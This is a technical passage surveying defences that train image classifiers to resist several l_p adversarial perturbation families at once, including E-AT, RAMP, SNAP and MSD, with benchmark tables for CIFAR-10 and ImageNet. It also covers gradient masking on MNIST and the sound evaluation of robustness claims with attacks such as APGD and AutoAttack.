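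The model that Schott and colleagues tested resists some attacks, but neither of its two versions resists all three families they tried. Maini and colleagues cite the results at radii of 0.3 for l_infinity, 1.5 for l_2 and 12 for l_0, which limits how many pixels may change. The plain version had 80% accuracy against l_2 attacks, 78% against l_0 and 8% against l_infinity. The other version first turns every pixel fully black or white, which removes most l_infinity noise because nearly all MNIST pixels are already black or white. This raised accuracy against l_infinity to 77% but lowered it against l_2 to 39%.

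The union accuracies are therefore at most 8% and 39%. MSD reached 58.4% on the same dataset with a larger l_2 radius and an ordinary network, although the third family and the attacks were different. Analysis by synthesis has also been limited to MNIST. Maini and colleagues left it out of their CIFAR-10 experiments because it does not scale.

### Specialists behind a detector

Another option is to train one specialist per family and combine them. Tramèr and Boneh described a problem with averaging the specialists' outputs, which is that an attack one specialist resists can still fool the ensemble by fooling another specialist badly enough. Suppose specialist A resists l_infinity attacks and specialist B resists l_1 attacks, and that a positive score means the correct class. On a clean image both give +1. An l_infinity attack may lower A's score only to +0.5 but push B's to −3, so that the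 average is −1.25 and the answer is wrong. An l_1 attack can do the same with the roles reversed.

A detector avoids the averaging by sending each image to one specialist. Some routing mistakes are harmless, because either specialist can take a clean image or one whose perturbation is small enough to lie in both balls. The defense fails when an attacker finds a perturbation that makes a specialist misclassify the image and also makes the detector send the image to that specialist.

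Croce and Hein's single-norm networks show how much union accuracy depends on the detector. If the detector always sent l_infinity attacks to the l_infinity network and l_1 attacks to the l_1 network, union accuracy over the two families could be as high as 48.1%, the lower of the two networks' accuracies in their own norms. If the attacker controlled the detector's choice, every l_1 attack would go to the l_infinity network, which is only 6.3% accurate against l_1 attacks.

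The detector therefore has to be robust to every family itself, which is the original problem in a different form. This form may be easier, because telling a few large changes from faint noise across the whole picture doesn't require recognizing the object in it. The 2022 defence of Maini, Chen and colleagues relies on this difference. Its reported gain over joint training depends on the strength of the attacks that targeted the detector and the specialists together.

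## Fine-tuning a model that already resists one family

All the joint training schemes described so far start from random weights. But large networks that resist l_infinity or l_2 attacks are free to download from collections such as RobustBench, and they already have much of the robustness a joint model needs. On CIFAR-10, one l_infinity-trained ResNet-18 has 48.1% robust accuracy against l_infinity attacks and 59.8% against l_2 attacks, but only 7.7% against l_1 attacks. In 2022, Croce and Hein showed that three more epochs of training on CIFAR-10, or one on ImageNet, can give such a network substantial robustness in all three norms.

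Fine-tuning saves a lot of time if the starting network already exists. On one V100 graphics card, fine-tuning a ResNet-18 for three epochs with their method takes eight minutes, while 80 epochs of MAX training from random weights would take more than ten hours. A defender who first has to train the l_infinity network needs another 3.4 hours, which brings the total to about the same as running their method from random weights.

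An ordinary network is a much worse starting point. After three epochs of the same fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 with no initial robustness reached 29.8% union accuracy, compared with 41.2% for the l_infinity-trained one. The ordinary network also lost far more clean accuracy. After fifteen epochs, its union accuracy was 40.0%.

### E-AT step by step

Extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT) trains on l_1 and l_infinity perturbations and leaves out l_2, for the geometric reason given earlier. Each batch goes through four steps:

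1. Draw one of the two norms at random, favouring the one against which the network currently makes more errors.
2. Run that attack on every image in the batch (ten steps of APGD on CIFAR-10).
3. Add the share of misclassified images to a running average for that norm.
4. Update the weights on the perturbed images.

If rerr_p is the running average of the robust error in norm p, the probability of drawing p is

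$$P(p)=\frac{\text{rerr}_p}{\text{rerr}_1+\text{rerr}_\infty},\qquad p\in\{1,\infty\}$$

If the running error is 60% for l_infinity and 50% for l_1, E-AT chooses the l_infinity attack with probability 0.6/1.1 = 54.5% and the l_1 attack with probability 45.5%. One epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 batches of 128 images, so about 213 would get the l_infinity attack and 178 the l_1 attack. The split can be more uneven at the start of fine-tuning. If the l_infinity-trained ResNet-18 had the same errors in training as in testing, 51.9% for l_infinity and 92.3% for l_1, E-AT would choose l_1 for 64% of the batches, and this share would fall as the network learned to resist l_1.

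Each running average uses only the batches on which its attack already ran, so computing the averages requires no extra attacks. E-AT therefore takes about as long per epoch as training against a single norm. The averages reset at the start of each epoch.

The adaptive draw has little advantage over an even draw. Over five runs on the ResNet-18, both gave the same union accuracy (42.2%) when fine-tuning started from the l_infinity-trained network. The adaptive draw gained 0.5 points from an l_2-trained start and 0.7 points from an l_1-trained one, with spreads of 0.3 to 0.8 points between runs. Croce and Hein suggest that it helps most when the starting network is weak against l_infinity, the hardest norm on CIFAR-10.

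### Five schemes after three epochs

Croce and Hein also fine-tuned the l_infinity-trained ResNet-18 for three epochs with each of the older schemes. The accuracies are percentages, and the union column also gives the standard deviation over five runs.

| Fine-tuning | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting network) | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 151 |
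| SAT | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 41.0 ± 0.3 | 161 |
| AVG | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 40.6 ± 0.4 | 479 |
| MAX | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 ± 0.6 | 466 |
| MSD | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 42.6 ± 0.2 | 306 |
| E-AT | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 ± 0.8 | 160 |

All five methods raise l_1 accuracy by about 40 points and lower l_infinity accuracy by three to five. E-AT matches MAX in about a third of the time and comes within 0.4 points of MSD in about half the time. It beats SAT, which takes equally long, by 1.2 points. That difference is probably real, given the small spreads, and it makes sense because SAT uses a third of its batches for l_2 attacks, which the network hardly needs.

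The comparison with MAX is slightly less controlled because E-AT and SAT used APGD attacks in training, while AVG, MAX and MSD used ordinary PGD, with SLIDE for l_1. The weaker l_1 attack puts MAX at a disadvantage, and E-AT's lead over MAX is largest in l_1 (48.7% to 46.1%), so MAX might do better with APGD.

Training from random weights for 80 epochs gave union accuracies of 44.0% for MAX, 43.9% for MSD, 42.4% for E-AT, 40.4% for SAT and 40.1% for AVG. Three epochs of fine-tuning give about the same accuracy as full training for E-AT, SAT and AVG, and less than two points lower for MAX and MSD. (Maini and colleagues reported a higher 47.0% for MSD, but they used weaker attacks.) Longer fine-tuning helps E-AT somewhat. In one series of runs, its union accuracy was 41.2% after three epochs, 43.1% after five and 43.2% after fifteen.

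The choice of starting norm changes union accuracy by up to 2.8 points. After three epochs of E-AT, union accuracy was 42.2% for the network initially trained against l_infinity, 40.3% for the l_1-trained one and 39.4% for the l_2-trained one. Networks acquire l_infinity robustness slowly. The l_1-trained network's accuracy against l_infinity attacks rose from 22.0% to only 40.5%, while the l_infinity-trained network still had 44.3% after fine-tuning.

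### Larger networks and ImageNet

Fine-tuning is most useful for networks too large for most groups to train jointly from scratch. The largest network Croce and Hein used was a WideResNet-70-16, among the most robust to l_infinity attacks available at the time. Three epochs of E-AT raised its union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 8.1% to 51.2%. Its accuracy rose from 8.1% to 58.3% against l_1 and from 66.9% to 78.2% against l_2, but fell from 65.6% to 54.3% against l_infinity.

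This network was originally trained on extra images, so the fine-tuning also used 500,000 images from outside the CIFAR-10 training set, and these made up half of each batch. With them, each epoch took more than 10,000 seconds, and all three took more than eight hours. An l_2-trained WideResNet-70-16 ended at 49.7%. Both percentages come from 1,000 test images and could be off by about three points.

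On ImageNet, Croce and Hein fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks and two vision transformers, DeiT-S and XCiT-S, for one epoch each. The attacks used five steps for l_infinity and fifteen for l_1, where the search is harder. The table gives union accuracy at the usual ImageNet radii.

| Starting network | Starting norm | Before | After one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2019) | l_infinity | 0.0 | 21.7 |
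| ResNet-50 (2021) | l_infinity | 0.0 | 22.6 |
| ResNet-50 (2019) | l_2 | 13.5 | 23.1 |
| DeiT-S | l_infinity | 3.1 | 23.6 |
| XCiT-S | l_infinity | 2.7 | 26.7 |

The l_2-trained network did best of the three ResNet-50s, which was not the case on CIFAR-10. The hardest norm on ImageNet is l_1, and this network already had 14.0% accuracy against it before fine-tuning. Two epochs of fine-tuning raised its union accuracy to only 23.7%. SAT, the other scheme that runs one attack per batch, reached 21.1% from the same network and 19.4% from the first network in the table.

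An epoch of E-AT on ImageNet took about 13.5 hours, roughly midway between the times for l_infinity and l_1 training. A transformer that resists attacks in all three norms about a quarter of the time is still far from secure, but a day of computing had not previously produced comparable robustness at these radii.

### How fine-tuning erases robustness

Fine-tuning a network to resist a new norm can remove much of its resistance to the old one. Croce and Hein fine-tuned the WideResNet-70-16 on l_1 attacks alone, and in three epochs its l_1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 70.2%, the highest reported at the time. Its l_infinity accuracy fell from 65.6% to 33.9%. Union accuracy therefore could not exceed 33.9%, much lower than that of the network trained on both norms.

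E-AT limits the loss of l_infinity robustness by returning to l_infinity attacks every few batches, but each batch of l_1 attacks can still undo some of the l_infinity training. Jiang and Singh measured accuracy on the training images after one epoch and found that the network trained with E-AT had also lost a good deal of l_infinity robustness. In 2024 they proposed RAMP, which runs both attacks on every image and penalises differences between the network's outputs for the two attacked versions.

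### RAMP's two loss terms

RAMP first needs a pair of norms. Jiang and Singh look for the two attacks that conflict most, which they call the key trade-off pair, and choose it by the ball volumes discussed earlier. At the usual radii they use l_1 and l_infinity. Let q be the norm that the starting network already resists and r the other, so that q is l_infinity and r is l_1 for an l_infinity-trained network. For each batch of N images, fine-tuning then goes as follows:

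1. Attack every image with APGD in norm q and again in norm r, and record the class probabilities p_q and p_r that the network gives in each case.
2. Find the images that the network still classifies correctly under the q attack. Call this set γ and its size n_c.
3. On those images, compute how far p_r is from p_q.
4. On all images, compute the cross-entropy loss under both attacks and keep the higher value.
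5. Update the weights on the weighted sum of the two terms.

The third step uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$L_{KL}=\frac1{n_c}\sum_{i\in\gamma}\sum_j p_q^{(i)}[j]\,\log\frac{p_q^{(i)}[j]}{p_r^{(i)}[j]}$$

Here j runs over the classes. The fourth step is MAX with two attacks instead of three, and λ sets the balance between the terms:

$$L_{max}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{p\in\{q,r\}}L_{ce}\big(f(x'_{i,p}),y_i\big),\qquad L=L_{max}+\lambda L_{KL}$$

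Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. Under the l_infinity attack the network gives probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and under the l_1 attack (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The cross-entropy losses are −ln 0.6 = 0.51 and −ln 0.2 = 1.61, so this image adds the larger, 1.61, to the MAX-style term. The divergence is 0.6 ln 3 + 0.3 ln(3/7) = 0.41. With λ = 0.5, the value used for fine-tuning, the total is about 1.81.

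The MAX-style term only rewards a higher probability of the correct class under the l_1 attack. The divergence also penalizes differences between the network's probabilities under the l_1 and l_infinity attacks, which ties the new l_1 robustness to the existing l_infinity robustness. It excludes images on which the l_infinity attack already succeeds, because matching a wrong answer would do harm. Jiang and Singh call the method logit pairing, although the formula compares probabilities computed from the logits, which are the network's raw scores.

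### Mixing in ordinary training

When RAMP trains a network from random weights, it has a second component, meant to improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy. At each epoch, the program makes two copies of the current network. It trains one on clean images and the other on attacked images with the loss above. Let g_n be the resulting change in the weights of one layer under ordinary training, and g_a the change under adversarial training. For each layer, the program compares their directions and keeps part of the ordinary update if the two roughly agree:

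$$\cos(g_n,g_a)=\frac{g_n\cdot g_a}{\|g_n\|\,\|g_a\|},\qquad GP(g_n,g_a)=\begin{cases}\cos(g_n,g_a)\,g_n&\text{if }\cos(g_n,g_a)>0\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The kept parts of all the layers together form g_p, and the new network f^(r+1) is the old one plus a mixture of the two updates:

$$f^{(r+1)}=f^{(r)}+\beta\, g_p+(1-\beta)\,g_a$$

For example, a layer with two weights might have the updates g_n = (3, 4) and g_a = (10, 0). Their cosine is 30/(5 × 10) = 0.6, so the program keeps 0.6 of the ordinary update g_n, which is (1.8, 2.4). With β = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the layer moves by half of that plus half of g_a, or (5.9, 1.2). If the cosine were negative, the layer would move by only half of g_a.

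Jiang and Singh defend this mixture with an argument about noise. An adversarial update computed from a limited training set is a noisy estimate of the one that unlimited data would give. Let V be the average squared size of that noise, and D the squared distance from the ideal update to the line along which the ordinary update points. In a large network, mixing reduces the average squared error by approximately

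$$\beta(2-\beta)\,V-\beta^2 D$$

With β = 0.5 this is 0.75V − 0.25D, so mixing helps as long as D is less than 3V. Their ResNet-18 measurements meet this condition. After five epochs V was about 4.6 × 10⁻⁸, and D works out to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ from their other figures.

However, the proof and the algorithm keep different amounts of g_a. The proof keeps the true projection of g_a onto the direction of g_n, which in the example would be (3.6, 4.8), twice what the algorithm keeps. The two agree only when both updates have the same length. The measured benefit for a single norm is also modest. Adding the mixture to l_infinity training raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3%. The mixture adds little training time, since ordinary training takes 6 seconds per epoch and adversarial training takes 78.

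### What RAMP gains over E-AT and MAX

Jiang and Singh fine-tuned seven l_infinity-trained networks with both E-AT and RAMP, and tested them with AutoAttack. The table gives union accuracy in percent and includes the 2022 E-AT results for the same starting networks.

| Dataset | Starting network | E-AT, 2022 | E-AT, 2024 rerun | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 43.3 |
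| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-20 | 46.2 | 45.1 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 (2019) | 48.7 | 47.9 | 52.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 (2020) | 50.1 | 50.5 | 52.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 (2019) | 21.7 | 17.8 | 20.9 |
| ImageNet | XCiT-S | 26.7 | 23.4 | 29.1 |

The top figures, 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet, were the best union accuracies known to Jiang and Singh in 2024. In their own runs, RAMP beats E-AT on every network, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. The smallest and largest CIFAR-10 networks both gained 1.7 points, although Jiang and Singh write that the gain grows with network size.

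Part of the gain comes from extra computation, because RAMP runs two attacks where E-AT runs one. On an A100 graphics card, an epoch for the WideResNet-70-16 took 3,486 seconds with E-AT, 7,258 with RAMP and 10,330 with MAX. For the transformer on ImageNet, the times were 10.6, 22.6 and 28.2 hours. Still, doubling E-AT's epochs would probably not close the gap on ImageNet, because two more epochs added only 0.6 points there in the 2022 experiment.

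Jiang and Singh left MAX out of their tests on large networks because it had no public code or published figures. They compared it with RAMP and E-AT only when fine-tuning a ResNet-18 at two unusual sets of radii, where RAMP reached 60.1% and 36.9%, and MAX reached 60.0% and 36.6%. In these tests, attacking every image in more than one norm, as both methods do, seems to account for nearly all of RAMP's lead over E-AT. RAMP's divergence term may help more on larger networks, but showing this would require a comparison with MAX. RAMP's clearer advantage over MAX is that fine-tuning takes roughly a quarter less time.

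When training starts from random weights, RAMP's margin over MAX is just as small. RAMP reached 44.6% ± 0.6 union accuracy on CIFAR-10 with λ = 5, and 44.0% ± 0.2 with the default of λ = 2. MAX reached 44.0% ± 0.7, so RAMP's gain with λ = 5 is within the spread over trials.

That comparison may be unfair to RAMP, though, because Jiang and Singh copied the other methods' figures from the 2022 paper, which lists E-AT at 42.4%. In their own from-scratch runs, E-AT scored 40.5% and RAMP 44.5%. Those runs used slightly different l_2 radii, but l_2 was not the limiting norm in them. If their setup lowers every method's score in the same way, MAX would also have scored below 44.0% in it.

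### Two figures for the same E-AT setting

The two E-AT columns of the table should agree, since they describe the same method on the same starting networks. On CIFAR-10 they differ by at most 1.8 points. Croce and Hein tested on 1,000 images and Jiang and Singh on all 10,000, so the difference could be due to chance.

The differences are larger on ImageNet, where XCiT-S had a union accuracy of 26.7% in 2022 and 23.4% in 2024. The accuracies for the individual perturbation families narrow down the possible causes.

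| Network | Paper | Clean | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S | 2022 | 68.0 | 36.4 | 51.3 | 28.4 | 26.7 |
| XCiT-S | 2024 | 68.4 | 38.1 | 51.8 | 23.8 | 23.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 2022 | 58.0 | 27.3 | 41.1 | 24.0 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 2024 | 58.2 | 26.9 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 17.8 |

Most of the difference is in l_1 accuracy, which is about five points lower in the 2024 results for both networks. A harder sample of test images would probably have lowered accuracy in the other columns too, so the choice of test images is unlikely to be the main cause.

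Croce and Hein also ran only the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack, while Jiang and Singh ran the full ensemble, which adds FAB and Square Attack. A stronger l_1 attack could produce this pattern, but a five-point difference from the added attacks would be surprising, because Croce and Hein had found earlier that the two APGD attacks alone accurately measure the robustness of adversarially trained networks.

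The third difference is in the training settings. For XCiT-S, Croce and Hein used a learning rate of 0.0005 and batches of 192 images, while Jiang and Singh used 0.0001 and batches of 64. Jiang and Singh's settings make three times as many updates at one-fifth the learning rate. They may therefore have changed the network less, which would explain why it kept more of its l_infinity robustness and has less l_1 robustness. The ResNet-50 fits this explanation less well, because it had half the learning rate but four times as many updates. The training settings still seem the likelier cause, but confirming this would require testing both sets of networks with the same attacks on the same images.

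The size of RAMP's ImageNet gain depends on the baseline. On XCiT-S, the gain is 5.7 points over the rerun of E-AT and 2.4 points over the figure in the 2022 paper. On the ResNet-50, RAMP's 20.9% is below the 21.7% in that paper.

### When the l_2 radius is larger

Jiang and Singh trained a ResNet-18 from random weights with the l_2 radius raised to 1.5 and the l_1 and l_infinity radii at their usual values. E-AT reached only 25.5% union accuracy because it does not train on l_2 attacks. MAX reached 35.6%, and RAMP, which switches its pair of norms to l_2 and l_infinity, reached 37.1%.

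Following their own rule, Croce and Hein would have added the l_2 attack at that radius. They had seen a milder form of the problem on MNIST, where the usual l_2 radius of 2 exceeds the predicted 1.7. SAT, which does run l_2 attacks, did better there than E-AT on average.

RAMP also led E-AT at seven other sets of radii where l_1 and l_infinity were still the pair, by 3.2 to 6.3 points in training from scratch. The largest lead came at an l_infinity radius of 16/255. RAMP's l_1 accuracy there was 15 points lower than E-AT's (32.6% against 47.7%), but its accuracy against l_infinity, the norm limiting union accuracy, was about 7 points higher (25.7% against 18.8%). E-AT's draw also favours the weaker norm, but evidently not strongly enough when one norm is this much harder than the other.

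### Shaped noise instead of a second attack

Random noise can do some of the work of the missing attacks. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) keeps ordinary l_infinity training and puts a layer in front of the network that adds random noise to every image. The method, called SNAP, learns how to distribute a fixed amount of noise over the input values. Every ten epochs, the program runs an l_2 attack on 20% of the training images and sets the noise variance of each value j to

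$$\sigma_j^2=P\,\frac{\sqrt{\mathbb E[\eta_j^2]}}{\sum_k\sqrt{\mathbb E[\eta_k^2]}}$$

Here η_j is the change the attack makes to value j, and P is the total noise power. Values that the attack changes a lot get more noise. The classifier's final answer is an average over several draws of the noise.

The noise is considerable. In one comparison the researchers set P to 160, giving a typical standard deviation of about 0.23 per value on a scale from 0 to 1. The shape of the noise distribution also affects accuracy. With the same total power, Laplace noise gave 35.6% union accuracy, Gaussian 31.9% and uniform 26.6%. Laplace noise produces more extreme values than the others, and these resemble the few large changes of an l_1 attack.

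The researchers added SNAP to several kinds of l_infinity training for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. FastAdv trains on single-step attacks. The table gives accuracies as percentages and times for a whole training run on one P100 graphics card.

| Training | l_infinity | l_1 | Union | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.8 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 354 |
| PGD with SNAP | 44.8 | 40.1 | 35.6 | 403 |
| TRADES | 50.2 | 19.8 | 19.7 | 516 |
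| TRADES with SNAP | 45.2 | 46.6 | 41.2 | 566 |
| FastAdv | 46.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 47 |
| FastAdv with SNAP | 40.4 | 36.6 | 30.8 | 69 |

SNAP adds about 18 to 22 points of union accuracy without any l_1 attack in training. The researchers estimate that it adds about 10% to training time, which is right for the slower methods, but the same extra minutes lengthen FastAdv training by almost half. In their tests, MSD with 50 attack steps still reached a higher union accuracy (47.0%), but it took 1,693 minutes. With 20 steps, MSD reached 37.3% in 690 minutes, so it took longer than TRADES with SNAP and had lower union accuracy.

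The attacks in these tests average over eight draws of the noise before computing each gradient, which is good practice. But they are PGD attacks with ten restarts on 1,000 images, not AutoAttack, and a similar test overstated the accuracy of MSD. The 41.2% is therefore not directly comparable with the 42.2% for E-AT.

SNAP also reported ImageNet results a year before E-AT. It raised the union accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 12.6% to 32.4% and of a ResNet-101 from 16.1% to 35.4%, with about 4% more training time. These figures are higher than those of E-AT and RAMP because SNAP used smaller radii, 2/255 for l_infinity and 72 for l_1, while E-AT and RAMP used 4/255 and 255.

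### Single-step attacks

Shortening the attack also saves time. With one attack per batch, going from ten steps to one cuts the forward and backward passes per batch from eleven of each to two of each. The danger is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the single-step attack but loses its robustness to longer ones. Training against l_1 attacks is especially prone to this, and it has happened even to some networks trained on multi-step l_1 attacks.

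*Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of Lp Threat Models*, a 2022 workshop paper, claims that a carefully chosen training objective avoids the problem. It reports worst-case robustness over l_1, l_2 and l_infinity similar to or better than that of multi-step methods, and the first l_1-robust network trained only on single-step attacks. If these results hold under AutoAttack, joint training from scratch would take several times less compute than E-AT. A network that has catastrophically overfit can withstand weak attacks but fail against stronger ones, so this claim depends more than most on the attacks used to test it.

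### A penalty on correlated weights

*S2O*, from 2026, tries to improve RAMP without changing its attacks. It treats a network's weights as random variables and proves a bound on robust error that depends on how strongly the weights are correlated. It then adds a penalty to the loss to reduce these correlations. The penalty uses only the inputs to the last layer, to keep the computation small. In single-norm training of a ResNet-18, the penalty lengthened each epoch by about a fifth. The bound covers l_2 perturbations, so it only indirectly supports training against a union of norms.

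The experiment on several norms trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at two sets of radii.

| Radii (l_1, l_2, l_infinity) | Method | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0.5, 2/255 | RAMP | 73.3 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| 12, 0.5, 2/255 | RAMP with S2O | 73.6 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| 12, 1.5, 8/255 | RAMP | 43.4 | 37.2 | 51.1 | 37.1 |
| 12, 1.5, 8/255 | RAMP with S2O | 43.4 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 37.5 |

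The gains in union accuracy are 0.8 and 0.4 points. The paper reports no spread over runs, and RAMP's own results at the usual radii varied by 0.2 to 0.6 points between trials. The RAMP rows are also identical to those that Jiang and Singh published, so they appear to have been copied rather than rerun on the same machines with the same code. A small difference in setup could account for the whole gain. None of the separate accuracies fell, which is mildly encouraging, but several runs of both methods at the usual radii would be much better evidence.

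*S2O* also reports gains on CIFAR-10 for two vision transformers, 0.6 points for ViT-B and 1.1 for DeiT-S. Both were trained and tested only against l_infinity attacks, so these results provide no evidence about union accuracy.

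## Testing a claim of robustness to several families

The best joint training methods differ by a few points of union accuracy, and changing the attacks can shift a single network's accuracy by more than that. The MSD network on MNIST lost almost seven points when Maini and colleagues added random restarts and more attacks.

A sound test takes five steps:

1. Fix the families and their radii in advance, and use the same ones for every model in the comparison.
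2. Run at least one strong gradient-based attack in each family, and preferably several.
3. Repeat the attacks from random starting points, and add attacks that use no gradients.
4. For each image, record whether any attack in any family succeeded.
5. Report clean accuracy, robust accuracy for each family and union accuracy together.

Counting image by image matters within a family as well as between families. Tramèr and Boneh ran three l_1 attacks on the MNIST network they had trained with AVG. Its accuracy under each attack was 66.3%, 62.4% and 68.6%, but it classified only 53.9% of images correctly under all three, because each attack caused errors on some images that the others did not. Taking the lowest of the three would have overstated l_1 accuracy by 8.5 points.

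Two implementations of the same attack can give different results. Maini and colleagues ran l_infinity PGD on their l_2-trained CIFAR-10 network, using both their own implementation and one from Foolbox, a public library of attacks. The network's accuracy was 48.4% under their implementation and 28.5% under Foolbox's. On the MSD network their implementation was the stronger attack, leaving 48.0% accuracy compared with 53.5% for Foolbox's, so neither would have been enough alone to test both networks.

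The three kinds of accuracy in the last step are also useful as checks on one another. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label has 10% accuracy under every attack, and only its clean accuracy, also 10%, shows that it is useless. A defender can't tell from union accuracy alone which family to work on next.

### Gradient masking on MNIST

The best-documented failure of joint training comes from MNIST, the easiest dataset in this literature. Tramèr and Boneh trained a small convolutional network on l_1, l_2 and l_infinity attacks together, with radii of 10, 2 and 0.3. They attacked it with both gradient-based and gradient-free methods. The table compares its accuracy, in percent on 1,000 images, with that of a network trained only on l_infinity attacks.

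| Attack | Uses gradients | l_infinity only | AVG | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity: PGD | yes | 91.1 | 76.7 | 71.7 |
| l_1: SLIDE | yes | 66.9 | 66.3 | 72.1 |
| l_1: Pointwise Attack | no | 15.0 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
| l_2: PGD | yes | 78.1 | 77.7 | 75.7 |
| l_2: Boundary Attack | no | 14.0 | 64.6 | 59.7 |
| All l_1 attacks | | 12.1 | 53.9 | 62.6 |
| All l_2 attacks | | 11.3 | 58.3 | 56.0 |
| Union | | 6.8 | 49.9 | 52.4 |

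The MAX network keeps at least 70% accuracy under each gradient-based attack, including two slower ones that the table omits. The gradient-free attacks fool it on many more images, and its union accuracy is 52.4%. In the l_2 norm, the l_infinity-trained network keeps 78.1% accuracy under PGD but only 14.0% under the gradient-free Boundary Attack.

Tramèr and Boneh traced the gap to the first layer of the l_infinity-trained network. Nearly all of its filters have very small weights, but three of them have one large weight each, and these act on a single pixel value x as a threshold:

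$$z=\text{ReLU}\big(\alpha\,(x-t)\big)$$

The threshold t is 0.3 or 0.7. In one well-known network from Madry and colleagues, the strongest such filter has α = 1.34 and t = 0.3. For a pixel that starts out black, it behaves as follows:

| Pixel value x | Filter output z | Slope of z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 1.34 |
| 1 (white) | 0.94 | 1.34 |

An l_infinity attacker with a radius of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, where the output is still zero, so the filter gives real protection against this attack. An l_1 attacker with a radius of 10 can turn ten black pixels white and push the output at each to 0.94. But the slope is zero at x = 0, so the gradient gives an attack almost no information about which of the several hundred black pixels to raise, or whether raising any of them would help.

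Gradient-free attacks avoid the problem by using only the predicted label. The Pointwise Attack starts from an image with so much noise that the network misclassifies it, then restores pixels to their original values for as long as the label stays wrong. The Boundary Attack also starts from a misclassified image, and moves towards the original along the border between the two labels. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around two test images and found that it rose in sharp steps, in directions at right angles to those that PGD had explored.

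PGD still works in the l_infinity norm. Most MNIST pixels are fully black or fully white, so a change of up to 0.3 leaves them between 0 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 1. They cross neither threshold, so the loss stays smooth. The l_infinity-trained network kept 98.5% accuracy under a gradient-free l_infinity attack, so that attack is much weaker than PGD on this network.

A network can reach a lower training loss on l_2 PGD by masking its gradients than by becoming robust. Against l_2 PGD, the l_infinity-trained network is more accurate (78.1%) than the network trained on that attack (74.7%). Under all the l_2 attacks, the l_infinity-trained network's accuracy falls to 11.3%, while the l_2-trained network's is 71.8%. Training Tramèr and Boneh's l_2 network therefore reached a worse solution to the training problem, but that solution was luckily robust.

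Joint training makes the masked solution more likely. The l_infinity examples encourage the network to learn thresholds, which mask the gradients that the l_1 and l_2 attacks need to generate the other training examples. Tramèr and Boneh took this as evidence against the earlier belief that training on a strong gradient-based attack prevents masking. They suggested training on gradient-free attacks or extending provable defences to several norms, but acknowledged that both would require a lot of computation.

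The masking is not inevitable, though. Maini and colleagues found fewer threshold filters in their MSD network, which had 70.4% accuracy under l_1 PGD and 70.7% under the Pointwise Attack. Their AVG network had 66.5% under PGD and 45.4% under the Pointwise Attack. Such a large gap is a clear warning sign of masking, because the Pointwise Attack uses only labels, so it has less information than PGD and should normally do worse. Maini and colleagues also report that changing a random number of values at each l_1 step reduced masking.

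### The l_1 model of 2020 and the arrival of APGD

Weak attacks can also make a network look too robust on CIFAR-10, where threshold filters are not the usual explanation. The l_1-trained network of Maini and colleagues withstood little besides its own training attack. It kept only 7.9% accuracy against all their l_1 attacks combined, and 0.0% against all their l_2 attacks combined. Gradient-based attacks were enough to expose the weakness in the l_2 norm. Their own l_2 PGD left 28.9% accuracy, but DDN, which is also gradient-based, left 0.1%.

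Croce and Hein later built an l_1 version of APGD that searches the ball much better. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists its main features. At each step, the attack changes a limited number of values according to the sign of the gradient, without momentum. It adjusts its settings at checkpoints according to how sparse the perturbation is. It also projects exactly onto the part of the l_1 ball that contains valid images, whose values all lie between 0 and 1.

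A small example shows why the exact projection helps. Suppose an image has two values, 0.9 and 0.2, the l_1 radius is 0.7, and the attack proposes adding 0.6 and 0.5. Projecting onto the l_1 ball first gives (0.4, 0.3). The first value can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, so clipping then gives (0.1, 0.3), which uses 0.4 of the 0.7 allowed. The exact projection gives (0.1, 0.5), which uses 0.6. On a real image with many values near 0 or 1, clipping can leave much of the allowed l_1 perturbation unused.

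The new attack changed training by supplying useful l_1 examples in few steps, and both E-AT and RAMP rely on it. It also extended AutoAttack to cover l_1 as well as l_2 and l_infinity. High l_1 accuracies from before that time need retesting before anyone compares them with later ones.

### What AutoAttack runs

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, skipping any image that an earlier attack has already caused the classifier to misclassify. The first two attacks are APGD with different losses. At fixed checkpoints, APGD halves its step size if it has made too little progress, then continues from the best perturbation found so far.

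The first APGD run maximises the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second uses the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. With z for the network's raw class scores, y for the correct class, and z_(1) and z_(3) for the largest and third-largest scores, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The DLR loss protects against a simple form of gradient masking. Suppose the scores are (5, 3, 1) and the first class is correct. The cross-entropy is 0.14 and has a usable gradient. If the network multiplies all its scores by 100, its predictions stay the same, but the cross-entropy becomes so small that its gradient rounds to zero. The DLR loss is −0.5 in both cases.

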